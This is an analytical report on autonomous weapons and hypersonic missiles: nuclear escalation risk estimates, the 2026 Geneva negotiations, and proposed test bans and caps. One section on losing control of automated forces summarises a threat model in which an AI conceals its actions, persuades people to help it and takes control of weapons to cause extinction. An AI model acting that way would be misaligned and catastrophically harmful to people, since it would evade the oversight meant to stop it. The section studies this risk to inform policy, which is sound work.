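| Full exchange: 10% | 0.1% | 0.001% |
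| Full exchange: 60% | 0.6% | 0.006% |
| Extinction: 0.01% | 0.3% | 0.00003% |
| Extinction: 10% | 0.3% | 0.03% |
| All four at their lowest | 0.01% | 0.000001% |
| All four at their highest | 4.8% | 0.48% |

The chance of full nuclear war varies by a factor of 480 from the lowest row to the highest, and the chance of extinction varies by a factor of 480,000. The last step, from nuclear war to extinction, causes most of the extra spread. A reader can therefore reject any particular figure for extinction and still accept that the weapons add noticeably to the risk of nuclear war.

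The second step should be a net figure. If gliders reassure Russia that it could retaliate, as its government argues, they may prevent some nuclear use as well as cause some. If, for example, the weapons caused nuclear use in 5 wars out of 100 and prevented it in 2, the net figure would be 3 per cent, and the added chance of full nuclear war would fall to 0.18 per cent.

Bostrom gives a reason not to make the last figure too small. When an analysis finds a tiny risk, the chance that the analysis contains a serious mistake may be larger than the risk itself. Suppose the science implies a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction after a full exchange, but there is a 5 per cent chance that the science is badly wrong and the true figure is 20 per cent. The overall chance is then about 1.1 per cent, almost all of it from the possible mistake.

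### Mass killing with cheap drones

Cheap autonomous weapons could also kill large numbers of people without a nuclear war. Nobody has yet used them on that scale, so any estimate is rough. If each drone costs $500 and can kill one person, and nine in ten fail, killing a million people would take 10 million drones and $5 billion. Killing all 8 billion people would take 80 billion drones and $40 trillion. A country that made 10 million drones a year would need one year to make enough to kill a million people and 8,000 years to make enough to kill everyone.

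Automated factories could shorten that time greatly. But people would hide, jam the drones and shoot them down, and the last survivors would be the hardest to find. The mines, power stations and factories that supply the drones would have to keep running while their workers died. To threaten everyone, the attacker would need an industry that no longer depended on people and a reason to kill its own side.

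Genocide is a more realistic danger than human extinction. It has usually required many people willing to kill, some of whom could refuse. A government or armed group with enough autonomous weapons would need far fewer. In the 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, Bostrom classed genocide as a local terminal risk, one that destroys or cripples its victims but does not affect all of humanity. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of *Calamity Theory*, criticises this scheme for leaving genocide out of the existential category by definition. The objection is a good reason not to judge how much a crime matters by whether it is existential, but it does not make genocide a threat to the whole species.

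Drones could instead threaten humanity's future by keeping a tyranny in power. Bostrom counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe and gives the example of a stable global regime that blocks further technological change. Soldiers have sometimes refused to fire on crowds, and an automated army would remove that check. The regime would still have to rule the whole world and last indefinitely. Autonomous weapons would help it put down revolts but would not by themselves prevent quarrels among its rulers.

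### Losing control of automated forces

Klare uses "loss of control" to describe battles so fast and complex that commanders come to depend on machines, "with potentially catastrophic consequences". Control might lapse for minutes or hours, and the damage would be limited unless the fighting led to nuclear use, which is part of the chain of events described above. Drones that escaped their commanders' control would run out of fuel and ammunition.

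The second meaning of existential danger is that an AI turns weapons against humanity and people cannot stop it. Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction: the objective of doing so, control of the physical systems that create the threat, the ability to persuade people to help it and conceal its actions, and the ability to keep operating after society had collapsed. Autonomous weapons are most relevant to the second, because a government that puts an AI in command of its forces gives it control it would otherwise have to seize. Vermeer thought it plausible that someone could create an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally, but expected extinction to be immensely hard to carry out.

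ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins treat AI in warfare and the loss of control over a highly capable AI as separate routes to catastrophe, and regard the second as more directly linked to extinction. They cite a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in which 38 to 51 per cent, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10 per cent chance that advanced AI would cause extinction or something equally bad. Such answers are hard to compare because, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out, people use "doom" to mean extinction, the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society.

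Limits on drones and missiles would address only part of this danger. An AI that meant to kill everyone could use engineered diseases, which Vermeer's team judged a more plausible means of extinction than nuclear weapons. Keeping AI out of command would deny it one existing arsenal, but preventing the danger depends mainly on how developers build and control the AI.

### Whether to use the label

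The best argument for calling the danger existential is based on expected loss, the size of a disaster multiplied by its probability. Bostrom calculates that if a billion people can live on Earth at any one time for another billion years, at least 10 million billion lives are still to come. With the invented figures above, a 0.003 per cent chance of extinction is an expected loss of 300 billion future lives. If we count only people now alive, a 0.3 per cent chance of a war that kills 5 billion is an expected loss of 15 million lives, while a 0.003 per cent chance of losing all 8 billion is an expected loss of only 240,000. Someone who cares mainly about people now alive therefore has a strong reason to prevent the war whether or not anyone would survive it.

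Counting future lives also gives little reason to focus on these two weapons in particular. By the same method, almost anything that slightly lowers the chance of nuclear war, such as a better hotline, would count as saving billions of lives. A government choosing between a hotline and a missile treaty would still have to know which reduces the risk more.

A more practical argument for calling the danger existential is that the word might attract attention and restore some lost funding. Ord reports that the MacArthur Foundation, which had provided about 45 per cent of the funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction, withdrew from the field, and that experts had to leave it. The label also has a precedent, since Ord observes in *The Precipice* that people in the twentieth century discussed existential risk almost entirely "under the banner of nuclear war".

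Calling these weapons an "existential" danger can make people trust advocates less. Sagan's warnings about cooling after a nuclear war were broadly right, yet Teller could attack them as propaganda and point to the uncertainties, and later studies did soften the most extreme forecasts. Claims that hypersonic missiles threaten humanity's existence would be easier to attack, because a conventional glider cannot do so, and even the nuclear war it might start would probably leave survivors. "Multiplier of nuclear risk" is less striking but more accurate. It also directs attention to the second step of the chain, the only one that limits on these weapons would clearly change.

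Calling the danger existential can also encourage the wrong policies. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins note the criticism that talk of extinction could justify extreme measures, including pre-emptive military action. A government that believed a rival's drones or missiles threatened its existence would have a reason to build more of its own or to attack first.

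## Human control and the proposed rules for autonomous weapons

The governments that discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva are arguing about international humanitarian law, the rules that protect civilians and limit how armed forces fight, and they spend little time on nuclear war. In September 2026 their experts agreed on elements for rules on these weapons, but in November the governments could not agree that the rules should be binding. Any treaty that follows will probably be based on the September text, which was not designed to stop a war between nuclear powers from escalating.

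### The legal and moral case

Critics say armed forces will struggle to comply with three legal duties when they use autonomous weapons. Distinction requires them to attack only fighters and military objects. Proportionality forbids attacks likely to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. Precaution requires attackers to take all feasible care to spare civilians, including verifying their targets.

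In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), Aurel Sari, a law professor at the University of Exeter, divides verification into four tasks: gathering information, judging how reliable it is, deciding whether a type of object is a lawful target, and confirming that the particular object about to be hit is of that type. A pilot who picks a target for a guided missile can finish all four before firing. The crew of an autonomous weapon can decide in advance that mobile rocket launchers are lawful targets, but they must leave it to the machine to check whether the vehicle it finds an hour later is a launcher or, in Sari's example, an ice-cream van.

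The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes humanitarian law, thinks that machines may do technical work but people must judge whether an attack is lawful. It reasons that whoever activates an autonomous weapon must be satisfied that every strike it might make will be lawful, anywhere in its search area and for as long as it operates. Few commanders could be sure of that for a weapon that searches a city for a day, so the ICRC wants tight limits on such weapons' targets, search area and operating time.

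Sari objects that nobody can verify a target at activation, because there is no particular target yet. If people had to make every legal judgement beforehand, no autonomous weapon could ever be lawful, and the ICRC does not go that far. Sari sees three ways to comply after activation:

- The weapon could hand control back to a person before it attacks, which is slow.
- The weapon could make the legal assessment itself, but weighing civilian harm against military advantage is widely thought to be beyond current systems.
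- The weapon could break off whenever an attack might harm civilians or their property, which would make it less useful.

Sari and the ICRC would allow similar weapons with today's technology, mostly ones that operate where there are few civilians. They differ more about the future, because Sari would let machines do more of the checking as the technology improves.

Accountability is harder to secure. If an autonomous weapon mistakes a bus for a troop carrier, the operator may not have known it would attack the bus, and the commander may have relied on good test results. The state is still responsible, but a criminal court generally needs a person who intended the harm or knowingly risked it. The GGE on LAWS rolling text, a December 2025 draft, stated that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine and told states to investigate incidents. Investigators would still need records showing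 why the weapon selected its target.

Critics object on moral grounds that autonomous weapons kill people because sensor data matched a pattern, without anyone considering whether those people should be killed. This objection does not depend on how many mistakes the machines make. The ICRC, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), says governments must ensure that "life-and-death decisions are never handed over to machines". Gunners who shell a map coordinate do not consider each victim either, but a person has at least decided to attack that place at that time. The objection is strongest against weapons that target people and much weaker against those that shoot down missiles.

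### Better sensors and existing law

Russia's delegate told a United Nations meeting in September that autonomous weapons could significantly reduce the harm that war does. This is plausible in some situations. Soldiers at a checkpoint may shoot at an approaching car because waiting could get them killed, whereas a drone can wait and look closer. According to Sari, the radar-hunting Harpy breaks off its attack if the radar stops transmitting, which an artillery shell cannot do.

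But even a better camera may recognise a rifle without showing whether the man holding it is a fighter, a farmer or a soldier trying to surrender. A faulty target profile may also spread one mistake across a thousand drones, unlike an error by a single frightened soldier. Testing the Russian claim would require comparing the civilian harm that people and machines cause on similar missions, including the rare cases in which a fault affects a whole fleet.

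Russia also argues that existing law is enough, and that each state should decide how its people control the weapons. The argument about existing law works well against some of the proposed prohibitions. The December draft would prohibit states from using autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering or cannot comply with humanitarian law, but existing law already prohibits their use.

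It works less well against detailed limits on how long a weapon may search or how many attacks it may make, because existing law contains no such figures. Austria's delegate warned that without common rules there would be "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations". Governments already have different obligations. Türkiye, for instance, has not joined Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that sets out the duty to verify targets. On 4 September its delegate said that every "must" in the experts' text applied to each state only to the extent of its existing obligations, according to a United Nations transcript.

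### A ban, two tiers or a code

A complete ban on autonomous weapons would be the simplest rule to state. Requiring a person to judge each target would imply such a ban, though Sari says only a few commentators take that position to its conclusion. It would also outlaw the automatic defences that warships have carried for decades, which navies are unlikely to give up. Many campaigners and governments that talk of banning "killer robots" want to prohibit only some types and regulate others.

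That combination is the two-tier approach. The ICRC (2026) wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people directly or have unpredictable effects, and to let the rest attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks or radars. They could not attack a bridge or a school that soldiers were using, because such places become military targets only through their use. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, also wants to prohibit weapons that target people, as well as any that people cannot meaningfully control. In *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), the coalition complains that the expert group has not dealt with weapons that target people.

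Other governments prefer a non-binding code or declaration. The United States argued in 2021 that this would help clarify what the law requires and promote responsible behaviour, according to Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*. Governments can agree on a code faster than on a treaty, and countries that build the weapons may be more willing to join, but countries can abandon a code without breaking the law.

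A government that supports an "instrument" may want either a binding or a non-binding one. In a November 2025 working paper (CCW 2025), 42 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, including France and Germany, called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later, France and Germany were among the countries that wanted the result to be non-binding.

### What the experts agreed in September

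The expert group spent 30 days in formal meetings over three years, working from a draft that its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, kept revising. It began by characterising the weapons rather than defining them, which commits governments to less. On the last day the chair put the group's understanding of the wording on record.

On this understanding, an autonomous weapon is one that can identify, select and attack a target without human intervention. The group had considered and rejected definitions based on a weapon's purpose or main function. "What matters is what a system is capable of doing," the chair said. A weapon counts as autonomous if people have chosen the type of target, such as tanks, and it finds the individual tanks, but not if people have chosen the specific target or group of targets, such as a particular enemy formation.

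The limits of a "specific group" are unclear. A tank brigade may have a hundred vehicles spread over many kilometres. If an officer orders a swarm to attack that brigade, the drones will select which vehicles to hit and when, but a government could say that a person chose the group. Before the final session, Sari identified another weakness in the characterisation, which lists identifying, selecting and attacking as separate steps. A government might claim that a small human contribution to one of these steps takes the weapon out of the category.

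The December draft required "context-appropriate human judgement and control". A gun that fires at missiles over open sea needs less supervision than a drone over a town. The draft's measures for exercising control included:

- limits on the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks
- a ban on significant changes to the mission by the weapon itself, for instance through machine learning during the attack
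- a way to switch the weapon off in time, or to make it destroy or disable itself

Control in this sense can mean setting limits beforehand, without a person watching each attack. Türkiye's delegate insisted the final text did not require "constant direct human control". Several delegations had complained that the phrase about context was vague, but Sari thought a poor definition would be worse than none because it could mislead the governments that have to apply it.

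The text lost several provisions in its last two days. On 3 September the chair removed a paragraph under whose December version states were not to manufacture, acquire or transfer autonomous weapons that could not comply with humanitarian law. According to the transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like treaty language, and the chair feared that "should" would weaken existing obligations. Switzerland warned the same day that further cuts could endanger the whole package.

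American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the document further on the final day, after the UN had switched off its cameras and asked observers from campaign groups to leave, according to a Washington Post report relayed in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*. They removed a requirement for the weapons to be predictable and reliable, a reference to ethics, and a requirement for people to review targets identified by AI before an attack. The document also lost its references to design and development and its provisions on explaining and tracing a weapon's decisions, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). The group adopted the report in the early hours of 5 September, but it is officially dated the 4th because the chair had stopped the clock.

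Cutting traceability matters more than cutting predictability, because investigators need traceability to learn why a weapon hit the wrong target. Even without the predictability requirement, a commander may not use a highly unpredictable weapon, since humanitarian law already forbids attacks whose effects the attacker cannot limit. The final report keeps restrictions on weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law. It also affirms that compliance requires human control and judgement, in a sentence that both the United States and Russia accepted.

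### Five hard cases

The table applies the September characterisation to five systems.

| System | Who chooses the individual target | Does it count as an autonomous weapon? |
|---|---|---|
| Ship's defence gun with an automatic mode | The gun | Yes, even when the crew fires it by hand |
| Harpy | The Harpy | Yes |
| Drone that finishes its attack after jamming | The operator | No, unless it can also choose targets itself |
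| Anti-vehicle mine with a pressure fuse | Nobody; it explodes under any heavy enough vehicle | Unclear |
| Software that proposes targets for human approval | The officer who approves them, at least formally | No |

The ship's gun counts as an autonomous weapon because it can fire without approval, even though its purpose is defensive. A definition based on purpose would probably have exempted it. Under the two-tier approach, navies could keep such guns because they fire at missiles within a small area and have a crew that can switch them off. The rules would still require navies to test the guns and train their crews, which most already do.

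The ICRC's rule would allow the Harpy to attack radars because they are military by nature. But the crew may not know where the radar is, and so cannot weigh the harm to people living next to it. Limiting the Harpy's search area would do more to protect those people than a rule about types of target.

A Ukrainian drone with target lock does not count as an autonomous weapon because its operator has marked the target. If a software update lets the drone look for a similar vehicle after losing the first, it can choose its own target. The chair's explanation then seems to cover the drone even on missions where it hits the target its operator marked. An inspector could not tell from the airframe which version of the software the drone carried. It is unclear whether outsiders could ever check such software, which is a problem for any treaty.

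*Governing Lethal Autonomous Weapons in a New Era of Military AI* (Al Qubaisi, 2025) counts anti-vehicle mines as autonomous weapons because they work on their own once armed. But a pressure fuse cannot identify anything and responds the same way to a tank and a bus. A mine might therefore fall outside the category because it is less discriminating than a drone, while a newer mine that recognised the sound of a tank would fall inside it. The convention already has separate rules on mines, and the December draft allowed governments to exclude some types of system later.

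Targeting software falls outside the proposed rules for autonomous weapons because a person formally selects the target. A government that has an officer approve each target, however quickly, therefore avoids the rules entirely. The deleted requirement for human review mattered because it came closest to addressing the worry about hasty approval that the war on Iran raised. The December draft did include an instruction for states to reduce "automation bias", people's tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, but only for autonomous weapons.

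### How the November conference ended

The convention's parties met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 to decide what to do with the experts' report. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on binding rules and finishing them within a year. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026.

Russia led the opposition. It delayed the opening of the talks by demanding limits on the participation of the European Union and campaign groups, according to The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici* cites diplomats who told The Guardian that Russia had deliberately obstructed the talks, while the Americans had looked for wording that everyone could accept. The United States still opposed binding rules. Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye also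 preferred a non-binding agreement, while China and Iran supported a new protocol or were open to one.

The United States suggested taking five years to agree on a mandate, RBC-Ukraine reported, citing The Guardian. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch replied that governments can negotiate a treaty in 15 months.

The conference ended early on 21 November. Its president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, said some delegations had refused the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak. The parties instead told the expert group to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus in 2027 and 2028. In 2028 the group is to recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether it should be a binding protocol, according to A News. The same disputes over procedure kept the conference from reviewing how well countries were following the convention's existing rules.

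Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement", while the ICRC called it a missed opportunity. The mandate is at least more specific than the outcome in 2021, when the parties merely let the experts keep working without a concrete goal, according to News' *No clear mandate for negotiations on outlawing killer robots* (2021). The group now has a text, a deadline and a question to answer. But any party can still block agreement on the answer in 2028, and the governments that objected to binding rules have not promised to accept them then.

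### Support for a treaty and ways around consensus

Most governments say that they want new rules, but the number depends on what they have endorsed.

| What governments supported | Number | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| A resolution in a UN General Assembly committee, calling for negotiations on an instrument (October 2026) | 163 | A News, quoting the ICRC |
| A legally binding instrument (by August 2026) | 130 | Stop Killer Robots |
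| A treaty, in statements at the November conference | More than 95 | A News, citing Stop Killer Robots |
| Moving to negotiations (September 2026) | 76, including 70 parties to the convention | Human Rights Watch |

Campaigners compiled most of these figures, and the forums differ in size, with 193 members in the UN and 128 parties to the convention. Even so, support seems to shrink as the commitment becomes more specific. Voting for a resolution commits a government to little. Only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against the General Assembly's 2024 resolution on these weapons, according to Fakti's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons*.

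One way supporters could get around the consensus rule is to use Article 8 of the convention, which lets any party propose a new protocol in writing. The UN Secretary-General then asks all the parties for their views, and if at least 65 agree, the UN must call a conference open to every state. The 70 parties that supported negotiations in September would be enough, but some of them may have wanted negotiations only if the major military powers took part. The conference would also have to adopt protocols the same way the convention was adopted, so opponents who attended could reopen the argument about consensus.

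The General Assembly decides by vote, so no single country could stop it from starting negotiations. With 163 supporters, a resolution to start them could probably pass if most continued to support it. Russia has said that discussing the weapons outside the convention would be counterproductive, and it could boycott the talks, as could other countries that build the weapons. A treaty would not bind a country that refused to join.

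A group of willing countries could also write its own treaty, as others did for landmines and cluster munitions. The convention has produced no new law regulating weapons for 30 years, according to The Guardian, although a 2003 protocol deals with clearing up explosives after a war. Diplomats objected in 2021 that a ban would achieve little if only countries that did not make autonomous weapons signed it. Such a treaty could still help protect civilians by stopping its members from buying the weapons or letting others base them on their territory, but the objection is much stronger if the aim is to prevent a nuclear war.

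### What the rules would do for nuclear stability

Humanitarian law limits the harm an attack may do to civilians, but an attack that harms few civilians can still threaten nuclear stability, which depends on what the enemy fears. A drone that follows a missile submarine through empty ocean endangers hardly any civilians, and the submarine is military by nature. So are mobile missile launchers and many early-warning radars. The ICRC's proposal would therefore steer autonomous weapons away from people and towards the kind of target whose loss could make a government fear for its ability to retaliate.

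The proportionality rule would not correct this. As Sari describes it, the rule compares the military advantage of an attack with the civilian harm it is likely to cause. A strike on a remote radar might injure nobody and still persuade the other side that a nuclear attack was coming. A lawyer could try to count the victims of the war that might follow, but nobody could estimate their number reliably enough to decide whether to approve the strike.

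Some provisions would still help. Limits on area and duration would keep autonomous weapons from entering a rival's waters, and a way to switch them off would let commanders stop an unintended fight. Limits on the number of attacks could slow a flash war. In the earlier example, the last of 30 automatic replies was nearly 240 times as strong as the original attack. If each side's machines could reply only five times before a commander had to approve more, there would be ten automatic replies, and the last would be about six times as strong as the original attack. But governments would set their own limits under the December draft, and a navy that expected salvos of missiles would be unlikely to choose a limit as low as five.

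The text does not address some other dangers. The convention covers conventional weapons, so it would not restrict Russia's nuclear-armed underwater drone. Software that recommends targets or advises leaders in a crisis is not a weapon under the characterisation. The rules also do not deal with a government's willingness to send drones where it would not risk a pilot. The mandate for 2027 and 2028 concerns the application of humanitarian law. It also allows for "other possible measures", but no government has to raise nuclear escalation under that heading.

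Which countries join matters more for reducing the risk of nuclear war than for protecting civilians. Every nuclear-armed country except North Korea belongs to the convention, and Pakistan was among the 42 parties that endorsed the draft as a basis for negotiations. A weak agreement that included the United States, Russia and China could reduce the risk more than a strict treaty that they refused to sign. But it would need a rule that the Geneva text lacks, such as a ban on letting autonomous weapons attack early-warning systems or missile submarines without a person's approval.

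## Flight-test bans, numerical caps and range limits for hypersonic missiles

Governments have a text on autonomous weapons to discuss, but no talks are under way on limiting hypersonic missiles, and the two treaties that came closest to restricting them have ended. Arms-control specialists have suggested banning flight tests, limiting range or numbers, and accepting limits on gliders in exchange for limits on missile defences. Most of these proposals would reduce the fear of a disarming first strike, but they would do much less about the risk of a conventional strike on a radar or command post that nuclear forces also use.

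### The case for a test ban

Mark Gubrud, a physicist at the University of North Carolina, made the best-known case for a ban on testing hypersonic missiles in *Just say no* (2015). He argued that no country would plan a surprise attack around weapons it had not thoroughly tested. Engineers can do some of the testing in laboratories and wind tunnels, but only a full flight confirms that the missile works, and other countries' sensors can detect that flight. A test ban could therefore be verified without factory inspections.

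Gubrud wanted one country to announce a pause and invite the others to join, with a treaty to follow. He saw little risk in this, because no rival could perfect the missiles in secret and mass-produce them before others caught up. He also thought hypersonic missiles were "hardly sufficient" for a disarming first strike. This makes a pause safer for the country that begins it, but it also means a ban would remove less danger.

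Test results support the claim that these weapons need flight testing. Maitre and Delory (2023), in *Hypersonic missiles*, list five flights of the US Air Force's ARRW glider in 2021 and 2022, of which the first three failed. But they list only four of Russia's Avangard, between February 2015 and December 2018, and Russia declared it operational a year after the last one. A test pause starting in 2019 would have come too late to stop Avangard. If Russia also made flights that outsiders missed, tests are harder to detect than Gubrud assumed.

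Glider tests are probably the easiest to detect, because early-warning satellites can see the large launch rocket and probably the hot glider. A hypersonic cruise missile dropped from an aircraft has a much smaller booster and may fly only a few hundred kilometres, so a test deep inside a large country would be harder to notice. Countries without such satellites would have to rely on other governments' data.

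### Which flights to forbid

A ban has to distinguish weapons tests from civilian flights and from tests of older missiles. *Technical and Programmatic Consequences of a Hypersonic Vehicle Flight Test Ban* (Olguin 2019), a report from the US nuclear weapons laboratory Sandia, quotes a rule that Gubrud suggested. It would forbid flights of more than 100 kilometres, at more than 1 kilometre per second, by any aerodynamic vehicle less than 15 metres long or 2 metres across. It could exempt space launches, ballistic missile launches and re-entries. At high altitude, 1 kilometre per second is about Mach 3.3, so the rule would not cover India's BrahMos cruise missile, which is slightly slower.

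Gubrud chose the size limit to leave room for "space planes", large craft that might one day cross oceans in an hour or fly to orbit. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment, who debated the ban with Gubrud and the Indian rocket engineer Rajaram Nagappa in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought this loophole would make the ban useless. Zhao (2015), in *Banning Hypersonics*, pointed out that armed forces could use the large craft to deliver munitions. Developers would also probably start with smaller test vehicles that look much like cruise missiles.

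A strict size limit would close the loophole for small vehicles, but it would also stop civilian research. It would have banned flights of the X-43A, an American research craft less than 4 metres long. Governments could allow such flights with advance notice and foreign observers, though observers might not be able to tell whether engineers would later use the data for a missile.

Steerable warheads on ballistic missiles cause a second problem of definition. Zhao notes that they differ from gliders only in where the ballistic part of the flight ends and in how much they can manoeuvre. A warhead falling from an altitude of 100 kilometres covers about 130 kilometres of ground at an angle of 38 degrees, as on the efficient arc described earlier, and about 270 at 20 degrees, as on the flattened arc. Without an exemption for re-entry, Gubrud's rule could therefore forbid tests of steerable warheads,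 which China has already deployed on its DF-21D anti-ship missile. Bugos and Reif quote Acton as saying that "China will never sign up" to a ban that covers all manoeuvring warheads.

The exemption would let a country describe a short glide as part of a re-entry. A limit on how far a vehicle may fly level after re-entry would cover long-range gliders, which fly level for thousands of kilometres, but it would be much harder to apply to a glider with a range of a few hundred kilometres. Any limit would be arbitrary, but so was the 500-kilometre threshold in the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, and both parties destroyed missiles according to it.

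### Who would gain and lose

Zhao also doubted that any of the three big powers would want a test ban. Many American officials believed that hypersonic technology would transform warfare, and the United States had already refused to limit missile defence. Russia and China wanted hypersonic missiles in order to get past those defences. They also feared American precision weapons that fly below hypersonic speed, which a ban would not cover.

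Olguin argued that a flight-test ban would preserve the position of whichever country was ahead, which in 2019 was arguably China, at least in some areas. China had probably collected enough data to deploy its glider without more tests. Countries with small programmes would have little reason to continue, because they could never prove their designs. Olguin suggested that India might support a ban to hold back Pakistan and, citing the *Bulletin* debate, that Pakistan might see it as discriminatory.

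The closest comparison to a hypersonic flight-test ban is the 1996 treaty that bans nuclear test explosions. Before it opened for ratification, countries had carried out more than 2,000 tests, including 1,054 by the United States. The treaty has never entered into force, but every country that signed it has stopped testing. American laboratories use data from past tests to certify each year that their warheads still work. Olguin expects a hypersonic ban to be more restrictive because scientists understand hypersonic flight less well than nuclear explosions. He presents the added restriction as a drawback, but it is also why a ban might work.

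Olguin thinks civilian aviation and space travel would suffer most. He cites estimates that fully reusable hypersonic craft could cut the price of reaching orbit from $5,000–10,000 per pound to less than $500 and carry passengers anywhere in two to three hours. Gubrud considered the economics of such craft "highly dubious". Reusable rockets have since lowered launch costs without scramjets, and Gubrud's rule would exempt them.

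In *Hypersonic Vehicle Flight Test Ban Q&A*, Olguin asks what the world would gain from a ban and answers "Not much." He concedes that a ban might bring short-term gains in stability, and that a ban on military tests alone would "at best slow down" the weapons, but Klare wants that delay. Sandia has an interest in the outcome because it designed and flew an early American winged re-entry vehicle, though Olguin writes in a personal capacity.

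### What a test ban could still stop

A flight-test ban adopted in 2026 would not remove the gliders that Russia and China have already deployed. Borrie, Dowler and Podvig warned in 2019 that such a ban might temporarily speed up testing, as countries hurried to finish before the deadline.

A flight-test ban could prevent countries from proving that new hypersonic weapons work. China's orbital glider reportedly landed far from its target in 2021, and its designers could hardly trust an improved version without more flights. Russia plans to move Avangard from the ageing SS-19 to the new Sarmat missile, which had a silo accident in September 2024 and a failed launch in November 2025. Under a ban, Russia could test Sarmat with ordinary warheads but not with Avangard. Confidence in the deployed gliders would also decline slowly as parts aged and manufacturers replaced them.

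The United States would lose the most from a flight-test ban, because its conventional gliders have to be more accurate than nuclear ones and so need more testing. Russia could keep Avangard, a nuclear glider that works well enough, while the United States gave up improving weapons it had only just begun to field. American negotiators would probably ask for something in return, such as the removal of Avangard. India, Japan and other countries still developing such missiles would be more likely to accept a ban if the United States, Russia and China also accepted limits on the ones they had.

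### A ban by range

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 required the United States and the Soviet Union to eliminate all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. It covered conventional missiles as well as nuclear ones, so nobody had to determine whether a warhead was nuclear. Klare proposes a similar agreement that would either ban hypersonic missiles or cap their numbers, whether they are launched from the ground, ships or aircraft.

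A new treaty modelled on the old one would miss many of today's missiles.

| Missile | Launched from | Approximate range | Covered by a ground-launched ban of 500–5,500 km? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DF-17 (China) | Ground | 1,500–2,000 km | Yes |
| Dark Eagle (US Army) | Ground | 2,800 km | Yes |
| Oreshnik (Russia) | Ground | Intermediate | Yes, though it is not a glider |
| Avangard (Russia) | Ground | At least 10,000 km | No, its range is too long |
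| Kinzhal (Russia) | Aircraft | 1,500 km | No |
| Tsirkon (Russia) | Ships and submarines | 500–1,100 km | No, except for a land-based version |
| HACM (United States) | Aircraft | 500 km | No |

The drafters would also have to name gliders explicitly. The 1987 treaty defined a ballistic missile as one that follows a ballistic path for most of its flight and a cruise missile as self-propelled, and a glider fits neither definition.

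A range ban would increase warning time near borders the most. Russia's embassy in Washington complained in July 2021 that American hypersonic missiles in Europe would leave Russia "little to no decision time". The ban would also eliminate the DF-17, and with it the uncertainty over whether a particular missile carries a nuclear warhead.

China is the main obstacle because it never joined the 1987 treaty and has built much of its missile force in the range that the treaty covered. Russia proposed opening the treaty to all countries in 2007, and the United States briefly supported the idea. Vladimir Putin said in December 2018 that a broader treaty would still be worth pursuing, but by then the United States had accused Russia of building a forbidden missile. The United States suspended its obligations in February 2019 and left the treaty that August.

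Borrie, Dowler and Podvig list a revived and wider INF Treaty as one possible way to limit gliders. China would need a strong reason to give up missiles that its plans for a war over Taiwan depend on, especially since American submarines and bombers would remain in the Pacific. A ban limited to Europe is easier to imagine. According to Grajewski's *Nuclear breakdown* (2026), Russia has made only three or four Oreshniks, and the factory that builds them also makes the intercontinental missiles Russia needs. A European ban would not cover China's DF-17, however, and Russia would want assurance that the United States could not quickly bring missiles back from Asia.

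### A cap on deployed launchers

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It also allowed up to 18 inspections a year, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026). Conventional warheads on intercontinental missiles counted towards the limits, so a country that wanted to deploy them had to give up nuclear ones.

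Borrie and colleagues noted in 2019 that gliders did not fit New START's definition of a ballistic missile, which required "a ballistic trajectory over most of its flight path". When the US Senate approved the treaty, it adopted an understanding that exempted gliders. Avangard still came under the cap because Russia put it on the SS-19, an existing type of intercontinental missile that the treaty already counted. A glider on a newly designed rocket might have escaped the cap.

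Pranay Vaddi and James Acton proposed closing this gap in the next treaty. Bugos and Reif report that the treaty's main limits would cover all ground-launched gliders of intercontinental range, whether nuclear or conventional. Vaddi and Acton would also count air-launched gliders with ranges above 4,500 kilometres and add a clause to bring in new kinds of weapon as countries developed them. Russia worries that American gliders could destroy its nuclear missiles even with conventional warheads, so a cap on nuclear gliders alone would not reassure it.

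Heather Williams, a specialist in nuclear policy, suggested a more flexible version. The United States and Russia might each be limited to 1,000 nuclear warheads on 600 delivery vehicles, with gliders and short-range nuclear weapons included in the total. Each government could choose its own mix, but once it reached the limit, adding gliders would mean giving up other delivery vehicles. A country with 550 other delivery vehicles could have 50 gliders, for example, but would have to give up 30 of those vehicles to have 80.

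A cap addresses the fear of a disarming strike because such a strike needs large numbers of missiles. Suppose, for illustration, that a country has 200 mobile launchers, the attacker knows where they all are, and each glider has a 50 per cent chance of destroying its target. Two gliders aimed at each launcher would destroy it 75 per cent of the time. With 400 gliders, the attacker could expect to destroy 150 launchers and leave 50. With a cap of 100 gliders, still aimed two to a launcher, it could expect to destroy about 38 and leave 162. The attacker would also have cruise and ballistic missiles, so the cap would be much less reassuring if it did not cover those too.

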